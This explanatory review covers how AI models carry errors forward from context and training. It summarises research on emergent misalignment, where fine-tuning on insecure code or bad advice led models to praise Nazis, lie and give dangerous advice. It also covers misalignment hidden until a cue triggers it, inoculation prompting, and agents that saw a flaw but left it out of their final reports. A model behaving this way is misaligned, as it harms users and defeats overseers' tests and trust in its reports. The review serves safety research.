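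The models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in the reasoning that was inspected. Removing older turns from the conversation also helped a model that didn't reason, which fits the second explanation. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their steps was not enough to remove the effect.

Reasoning doesn't protect against every error in the context, since the agents that copied insecure code were also reasoning. This is probably because programmers often want new code to match existing code, whereas nobody wants a new total to repeat the errors in earlier totals.

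### A wrong number that stays wrong

An earlier error can make later results wrong without making the model more likely to make new mistakes. If a running total is 63.00 too low at one step, every later total will also be 63.00 too low, even if the model adds correctly from then on.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a longer task separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two integers, and flag any code that had appeared before. In 20 runs, it never misnumbered a record. It made mistakes in flagging repeated codes more often after step 200, partly because some repeats were then much further apart.

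Serval then added 10 to one of the record numbers in the model's history, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the numbers were still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When Serval also stated the last correct number before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Keeping the wrong count was reasonable, because the instructions asked the model to continue from its previous number.

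A single reminder was less reliable than repeated ones. In another test, irrelevant text before each message made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. It never lost count when the right number was repeated before every message. When it got only one reminder, after its first error, it recovered for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but later lost count again in 4 of those 8. The test covered only one artificial task and one small model, but a single correction might fail elsewhere too if a long history contradicts it.

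### Pasting a flawed example into a prompt

Suppose an employee wants a model to write a script for checking expense claims, and she has an old one that contains a bug. She should leave the old script out of the model's context unless the model needs it. If she includes it, she should describe the bug, because a specific description seems to help far more than a general request to look for bugs.

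In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 212 programming tasks where the original developers' solution had introduced a defect. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 14.8% of all 212 without introducing the defect. When the prompt described the defect, their average success rate was 91.2%. Patel and colleagues also cite two benchmarks in which agents had to find and fix existing bugs without a bug report. The best results were 20.0% and 9.5%.

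The employee should delete the faulty lines rather than comment them out, because the model could still copy them from the comments. She should also say what the script is for and give a test case, such as a claim for 181.40 that must produce a payment of 181.40. Once the model has finished, it is worth asking it separately to review the code. Most of the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could identify the flaw when asked, but only a few mentioned it in their final reports.

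If the error is in the model's own earlier answers, she can start a new conversation with the correct figures. Adding a correction to the old conversation would leave the error in the model's context.

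## When flawed training examples are taken as a sign of bad intent

A bug in a prompt can lead a model to write more buggy code, but training on buggy code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programs with security holes. It then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

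### Insecure code without a warning

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a Python task, and the assistant supplied code that an attacker could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. The trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

How often this happened depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports original rates of 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 20% rate rose to 65% when Betley and colleagues reworded the eight questions to resemble coding tasks.

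The training objective rewards the model only for reproducing the insecure code, so a model could satisfy it without changing in any other way.

### The same code with a stated purpose

Betley and colleagues compared three training sets:

| Training set | User's request | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
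| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course | The same insecure code | No |

The educational set did not produce the effect, so the flaws alone did not cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the stated educational purpose explains the insecure code without malicious intent, whereas an assistant that gives a user insecure code without telling them looks malicious.

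How much errors reveal about a person's honesty can depend on why she made them. Suppose an auditor finds ten wrong amounts in an employee's expense claims and wonders whether she was careless or dishonest. Suppose also that a careless person's errors favor her half the time, and a dishonest person's favor her 90% of the time. If all ten errors favor her, the odds of dishonesty rise by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. If only five do, the odds fall by a factor of about 165. But if her manager had asked for ten inflated amounts to test the finance department's checks, she would have entered them whether she was careless or dishonest, so the odds wouldn't change.

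Later tests only partly support the control. Dubiński and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the educational set. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, even though the prompt also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. For GPT-4.1, the stated purpose mostly confined the misbehavior to prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4o barely showed this pattern, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

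Nadaf couldn't reproduce the control result in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model. Versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and versions trained on the educational set gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The stated purpose did affect the first training step, which pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly harder when the code came without a reason. The difference was only about 7% of the push that both sets shared.

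The experiment compares code that looks like sabotage with code that someone requested. None of its three training sets contains an honest error, such as a bug that a well-meaning programmer overlooked. The experiment shows that the context of a flaw can change what a model learns from it, but not that models treat honest errors as harmless.

### Wrong advice, odd tastes and real bugs

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field, and fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers,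 which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

A model had produced these errors on request, so Wang and colleagues also tested errors that people had made naturally. They used 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software projects and about 5,000 poor solutions to math problems. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment was below 1%. It was only slightly and inconsistently higher with flawed human data than with good human data.

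This is the closest available test of honest errors, and the result is reassuring. But the human data differed from the synthetic data in more than intent. GPT-4o had to invent the requests for the code. The human writing style also seemed to make models incoherent, since light rewriting by GPT-4o reduced the incoherence. Models sometimes became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so those that passed the coherence check may have learned little from the errors. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

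Training examples can make a model misaligned even when they aren't wrong or harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became somewhat misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. A learner could therefore infer bad intent from a demonstrator who is merely unusual.

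A consistent pattern of flaws seems more dangerous than scattered errors. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read training sets and rate how coherent and deliberate their flaws looked. For each set, they took the highest rating across 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. This rating correlated at 0.79 with how many of the 16 increased after training. But the researchers had designed the flawed sets to show misbehavior, and the harmless sets contained ordinary or checked answers, so the result doesn't show how well such ratings would recognize honest errors.

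The amount of flawed data matters too. In mixtures tested by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were bad. But some bad examples have much more influence than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of up to 60% after training on one selected 5% subset of the bad data and only 20% after training on another.

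Repairing bad examples may also work better than deleting them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained a model on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless conversations. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting the same answers had little measurable effect. Paraphrasing the bad answers without correcting them showed no clear benefit.

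### Bad examples in a prompt

Emergent misalignment can also arise from in-context examples, without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. They presented the advice either as the assistant's answers in worked examples or as documents to consult.

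Worked examples produced 30.0 percentage points more misaligned answers than documents for finance, and 31.6 points more for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was 16.4 points for false beliefs, which served as a non-harmful comparison.

The same questions and answers had no effect when the prompt labeled them as negative examples. When the documents came with an instruction to continue in the same style, the rate of misaligned answers for finance rose from 0% to 68.0%. Safe advice with the same instruction produced none in a related test. So the effect required both bad content and some indication that the model should continue it.

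This doesn't happen in every model. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

### Inoculation prompting

If a stated purpose can limit what a model learns from bad examples, a developer can add one deliberately. In inoculation prompting, the developer puts a one-sentence instruction to produce the unwanted behavior before every training example, then leaves it out when people use the model.

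In their first experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in capitalized Spanish, and the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When they began every example with "You always speak in Spanish," the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The sets covered insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. For insecure code, a more specific sentence also worked. It described an assistant whose code often had a subtle error but who was otherwise helpful and honest. A similar sentence that mentioned code but no errors didn't work.

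Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the flawed answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behavior. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model chooses between a flawed answer and a correct one, and gives the flawed one the probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where z is its score relative to the correct answer. Training on the flawed answer raises z in proportion to the slope of ln p, which is 1 − p. If the added sentence raises p from 0.01 to 0.90 before training, the initial push falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

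A separate 2025 paper by Wichers and colleagues, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, supports this account. It found that sentences that elicit the bad behavior more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterward. Developers can therefore compare candidate sentences without training a model for each one.

Inoculation doesn't remove the original error. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code even without the added sentence. If an office trained an agent on faulty expense claims and added a sentence explaining the errors, it might avoid wider misbehavior, but it would still have to correct the amounts.

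### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that several remedies can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. They call the result conditional misalignment, meaning that the model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. In the first three rows of the table, the resemblance comes from an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

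| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute insecure code to 20% of the training data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilute insecure code to 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 good conversations afterward | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| State an educational purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on good conversations left the least misbehavior, though the rate was still about ten times higher with the cue than without it. The first two rows are more worrying because ordinary tests would have detected almost nothing, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

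Inoculated models can still misbehave in response to cues that seem harmless. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI." In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the formatting of those answers. Inoculation usually brought the rate close to zero, but restoring the inoculation sentence raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the claim.

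The problem was smaller when the model had written the flawed examples itself, and when the examples included the reasoning behind the wrong answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with a sentence explaining them. When they later repeated that sentence, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the trivia answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning behind the wrong answers, and 6.3% when the researchers removed that reasoning from the same data.

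Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model in that work learned from its own attempts and reasoned throughout, which may help explain the better results in practice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative that uses adapters, small sets of added weights, and aims to leave fewer unexpected triggers.

### A change of persona or a matter of similarity

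Wang and colleagues explain the effect as a shift toward a persona, a consistent character that the model can imitate. They propose that a bad persona makes the flawed training answers more likely, so training strengthens that persona, including the rest of its behavior. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most important one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. The feature was much less active after training on natural human errors.

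Nadaf's evidence suggests that the structure needed for broad misalignment exists before the bad training begins. He gave an untouched model identical text, with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and measured the difference in its internal activity. Removing this pattern throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing it also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention didn't isolate the broader misalignment. These findings are compatible with the persona explanation, since the existing structure could be the persona that training strengthens.

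Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* against the idea that emergent misalignment comes from a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead told models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes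 Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would produce misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the training data presented the same content as code instead of advice. This result fits conditional misalignment, where cues matter, better than it fits a single change of character.

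Similarity might explain the result of the stated-purpose control without any inference about intent. Adding an educational request to the training prompts may make ordinary questions less similar to them. Questions about preparing class materials would then be more similar to the training prompts than ordinary questions are, and GPT-4.1 did misbehave more on them. Measuring these similarities for the insecure and educational training sets would help separate the two explanations.

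## Checking the reading with the demonstrator and by test

Unlike a set of training files, a person who has just recorded a task can usually answer questions about it, including about possible errors. Once a learner has a tentative reading of the recording, it can show the demonstrator what it inferred, ask about doubtful steps, request another recording and run tests. Several tools already turn one recording into a reusable procedure, but they leave most of this checking to the user.

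### From one recording to a reusable procedure

*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records the screen and every click and keystroke. It first cleans the log by joining keystrokes into words, applying Backspace so that only the final text remains, and removing stray clicks before a double-click. A model then describes each remaining action in four parts: what is on the screen, what the user intends, what the user does, and what should happen next. A planning model uses these descriptions as a loose guide when it does the task.

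A typing error that the employee fixed with Backspace would disappear from this record, but 118.40 would stay. The click on Travel would also stay, and the model would supply an intention for it, as it does for every action. The planner might still skip the detour. Zhang and colleagues do not describe any check for the demonstrator's errors or any stage at which she reviews the result.

The system completed 217 of 361 OSWorld tasks, or 60.1%. For each task, a person demonstrated a similar one with different details, so that the system couldn't succeed by repeating the recording. On a sample of 30 tasks, its success rate was 63.3% with a demonstration and 36.7% without.

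The agent in *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) follows a recording much more strictly. A model turns the recording into written steps, which the agent carries out in order. After each step, a verifier compares the screens before and after, and a backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen if the step failed. The agent completed 60% of 20 OSWorld tasks that three leading agents had all failed, compared with 40% without the verifier and backtracker. However, each recording showed the same task that the agent then performed.

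The verifier checks whether the agent has carried out the recorded step, not whether the step was right. If the recorded step leads to the Travel page and the agent reaches that page, the verifier will approve. The agent may ask a person for help when it can't recover from a failure, but repeating a recorded error doesn't count as a failure, so it won't prompt a request for help.

OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the guide to a feature of its current Codex app, uses filing an expense as its first example. The blog post *Record and Replay* (2026) dates the feature to June 2026. After the recording ends, Codex drafts a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent reads before doing a task. The skill covers when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* calls the skill "inspectable" and "editable", so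 the employee could delete the visit to Travel herself.

OpenAI doesn't say how Codex treats faulty steps, but in its guide it advises users to add "hidden preferences", such as default values for fields. The employee could add her reason for saving a draft, but she could also add her false rule about Miscellaneous. If the skill verifies the result by checking that the site accepted the form, it won't catch the wrong amount, the wrong category or the missing receipt.

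Other tools differ in what a reviewer can change. The tool in Cua's *Record a demonstration -> create a skill* writes a caption for each step and lets the user read the skill and watch the recording. *ALLOY* (2025) turns browser demonstrations into workflows that the user can edit. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a person or an agent reviews the descriptions and decides which text inputs may vary, but the recorded sequence of actions stays fixed. A reviewer could therefore notice the click on Travel but not remove it at that stage.

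*Work2Skill* (2026) deals with uncertainty more explicitly. Its agent rechecks particular images or moments of video while it writes a skill. If the recording doesn't settle a question, the agent must add a check to the skill or state the limitation. With these skills, GPT-5.5 fully solved 48.4% of 64 everyday office and personal tasks, up from 23.4% without guidance. A text version of ShowUI-Aloha's guidance raised GPT-5.5's rate to 37.5% but lowered Claude Opus 4.8's from 42.2% to 34.4%.

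None of this measures how well *Work2Skill* handles errors, because its developers discarded recordings that left out key operations or ended in a wrong state. Under that rule, the agent would never have received the expense claim.

### Showing the goal and the steps in words

The cheapest check is to show the employee what the learner has inferred. The format matters, because people tend to accept a plausible account.

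Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge answers that a computer-use agent had found on the web. Each person saw three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
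| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who missed an error often said that the process looked reasonable. The list did best, but each format was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. In a further study with 12 people, an interface based on the list helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who used the older interface.

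In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged whether an agent had completed an office task. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) when they had only the chat, and in 15 of 23 (65%) when they also had an editable diagram of the agent's steps. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the instructions, the steps and the output. Every run contained an error, so these figures don't show how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work.

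Some of those errors were in the instructions. One prompt swapped two groups of articles, and the agent followed it, sending each group to the wrong destination. This is similar to copying a demonstrator's mistake.

In both studies, people judged an agent's work on tasks the researchers supplied. Neither study measured how often people miss errors in a summary of their own recording. People might recognize their own slips more easily, but someone with a false belief would probably approve a summary that repeats it. *Looks Fine to Me (2026)* adds that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

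For the expense claim, the learner should therefore list requirements and assumptions next to the evidence for them. The demonstrator could easily approve "Enter the amount" without noticing a mistake, but is much less likely to overlook the mismatch if the list says "The claim is for 118.40 and the receipt is for 181.40."

### Asking where the answer changes an action

Confirming every step would take almost as long as doing the task. Wu and colleagues cite research that found that frequent confirmations interrupt the work, while waiting until the end to confirm lets errors accumulate. A learner can limit its questions to steps where the competing readings lead to different actions.

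Even then, an answer may not be worth much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner thinks there is only a 20% chance that saving a draft serves a purpose. If it does, leaving it out means a 10% chance of losing five minutes of work, or 30 seconds per claim on average. If it doesn't, saving wastes 3 seconds. The expected costs per claim are:

- delete the step: 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds
- keep the step: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 seconds

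The learner should keep the draft even though it has inferred that the step is probably pointless. A reliable answer would save at most another 2.4 seconds per claim, so the question is worth adding to a list the demonstrator is already answering, but hardly worth a separate interruption. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half of the 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions, and two of them especially wanted the questions grouped.

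The learner also has to ask the right question. *Grounding Task Assistance with Multimodal Cues from a Single Demonstration* (2025) had GPT-4o write its own questions after a demonstration. Adding the users' answers led to only minor improvements that weren't statistically significant.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, choose questions by looking for aspects of a task that vary between demonstrations. They extend the noisily rational formula by giving each feature of the task its own β:

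P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here, φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the trajectory, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably she attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects her behavior, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) behaves like one who forgot about it (βᵢ = 0). If the cup's distance from the laptop varies a lot, the robot says it is uncertain about that distance and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

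This method would never produce a question about Miscellaneous, because the employee chooses that category every time and the method treats low variation as a sign that she has made her wishes clear.

### Requesting a second recording

A second recording helps if it is made under conditions where an error and intended behavior would look different. Another claim with a different receipt would show whether the employee usually enters the full total. If she attaches the receipt this time, she probably forgot it before. Filing the same claim again would be less useful, because she might repeat what she did.

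Telling the demonstrator what the recording is for also helps. Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. They then asked for more demonstrations in one of three ways and measured how the learned reward changed, on a scale where the best and worst test trajectories differ by 1.

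| Request | Average change |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate again, with no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watch the robot's current behavior, then demonstrate | −0.016 |
| Demonstrate with attention to a named feature | +0.021 |

The changes are small, but only the specific request, which told demonstrators what the robot was uncertain about, helped. Watching the robot fail did not. The conditions were favorable because the request always named the right feature. The learning method also gave that feature more weight in the new demonstrations, so the gain didn't come from the wording alone.

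Asking for a specific demonstration changes what the recording is evidence of. If the learner asks the employee to show how she handles receipts, the employee will probably attach one. The recording then shows what she thinks she should do, but not how often she forgets.

### Testing where the slip and the goal come apart

A program that always types 118.40 will pass a test that uses the same receipt and counts the recorded claim as the right answer. A better test uses a case where the copied error and the intended rule give different results.

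*Work2Skill* runs a general version of this test, using a variant of each of its 64 tasks with changed names, values or constraints, such as the destination and date of a flight. Skills from the original recordings raised the share of variants that GPT-5.5 fully solved from 37.5% to 46.9%. The variants test whether a skill adapts to new requirements, but to test for a copied error, the office has to choose a change that would reveal that error.

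A test also has to check more than the main result. In one *Work2Skill* task, the agent had to book a restaurant table, check three alternatives and save two favorites. With guidance from ShowUI-Aloha, GPT-5.5 made the booking but left much of the rest undone, and scored 55 out of 100.

### Corrections can be wrong too

When a test goes badly, a person can step in and show the right action. However, in November 2026, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues reported in *Q-OIL* that such interventions were worse than ordinary demonstrations.

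Eight people with experience of steering robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They could take control whenever they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, of which about 40,000 came from interventions. To judge each action, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate program to do the task well and used its estimates to calculate

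steps to the goal after the person's action / steps to the goal after the best action.

A score of 1 is optimal. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. If the best action left 20 steps to go, the average demonstrated action would leave about 38 and the average intervention about 63. During 83.0% of the interventions, the arm made slower progress than an expert would have, and during 30.1% it moved further from the goal.

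The corrections still had some value, since the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. But people tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than at the first bad action. A learner that assumes the error happened when the correction began will often place it too late.

The study was small and used simulated robots, and its scores depend on the reference program's estimates. Nobody has shown that office workers correct software agents equally badly. Even so, a learner should treat a correction as evidence. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method gives corrected actions a bonus that encourages the robot to try them, but the task's reward still determines what it learns in the long run. On an expense form, the equivalent is to ask why the person made an edit and test the edited procedure again.

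### The full treatment of the expense claim

Suppose the learner has the recording, the receipt, the company's expense rules and some of her colleagues' claims.

| Step | Evidence | Treatment | Ask her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3: clicks Travel, goes back | She leaves at once and changes nothing there | Go straight to Claims | No |
| 5: types 118.40 | The receipt is for 181.40 | Enter the total from each new receipt, and correct this claim | Yes |
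| 6: chooses Miscellaneous | Nothing in the recording suggests an error | Take the category from the expense rules | Only for the source of her rule |
| 7: saves a draft | Few colleagues do it, and it doesn't change the claim | Keep it | With the other questions |
| 8: submits without a receipt | Colleagues attach one | Attach it if the rules require one | Only for the file |

Opening the site and clicking Claims (steps 1 and 4) don't need checking. The cause of the detour through Travel doesn't matter, because the learner should go straight to Claims either way.

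The learner should ask her about the amount, because she may have left out a personal purchase of 63.00. That is unlikely, since subtracting a purchase would rarely leave the same digits with two of them swapped. But the learner would be claiming money in her name, and she can answer in seconds. If the receipt was on paper, the learner has to ask for a copy first.

Asking her whether Miscellaneous is correct would be nearly useless, because she will say yes whether the rule exists or she only believes it does. Asking which rule she is following is more useful, because the learner can then look it up. If the written rules don't settle the question, the learner should ask a colleague who knows them, preferably in the finance department, since people in the demonstrator's own office may share her belief. Until the question is settled, the learner should mark the category as unconfirmed and leave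 the final choice to a person.

The learner should keep the saved draft, although a program that cleans recordings would probably delete it. Asking the demonstrator about it could also help. If she explains that the site times out, the learner can save long forms more than once.

If the rules require a receipt, the learner should attach one no matter why the demonstrator left it out, so the learner only needs to ask her for the file.

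The learner can put everything into one message, beginning with the goal as it understands it, which is to get her repaid for this receipt under the company's rules. The message would then ask:

- The receipt is for 181.40, but you claimed 118.40. Did you leave something out on purpose?
- Which rule says that this expense belongs under Miscellaneous?
- Is there a reason for saving a draft before you submit?
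- Can you send me the receipt, so that I can attach it?

She has already submitted the faulty claim, so the message should also offer to correct it. If her answers leave doubts about how she handles amounts or receipts, the learner can tell her which is unclear and ask her to record her next claim.

Before the learner files anything by itself, the office should test it on a practice copy of the finance site:

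- **A receipt for 96.20.** A learner that copied the old figure enters 118.40. One that learned to swap the first two digits after the leading one, or any other neighboring pair, enters something like 92.60. The right entry is 96.20.
- **An expense that the rules clearly put in another category.** A learner that copied her habit still chooses Miscellaneous.
- **A site that times out before submission.** A learner without the draft step loses the form, while one that kept it can reopen the draft.
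- **A receipt saved in a folder, with no reminder to attach it.** A learner that copied the omission submits the form without it.

Someone other than the employee should take the expected categories for these tests from the rule book. If she supplies them herself, a learner that files everything under Miscellaneous could pass.
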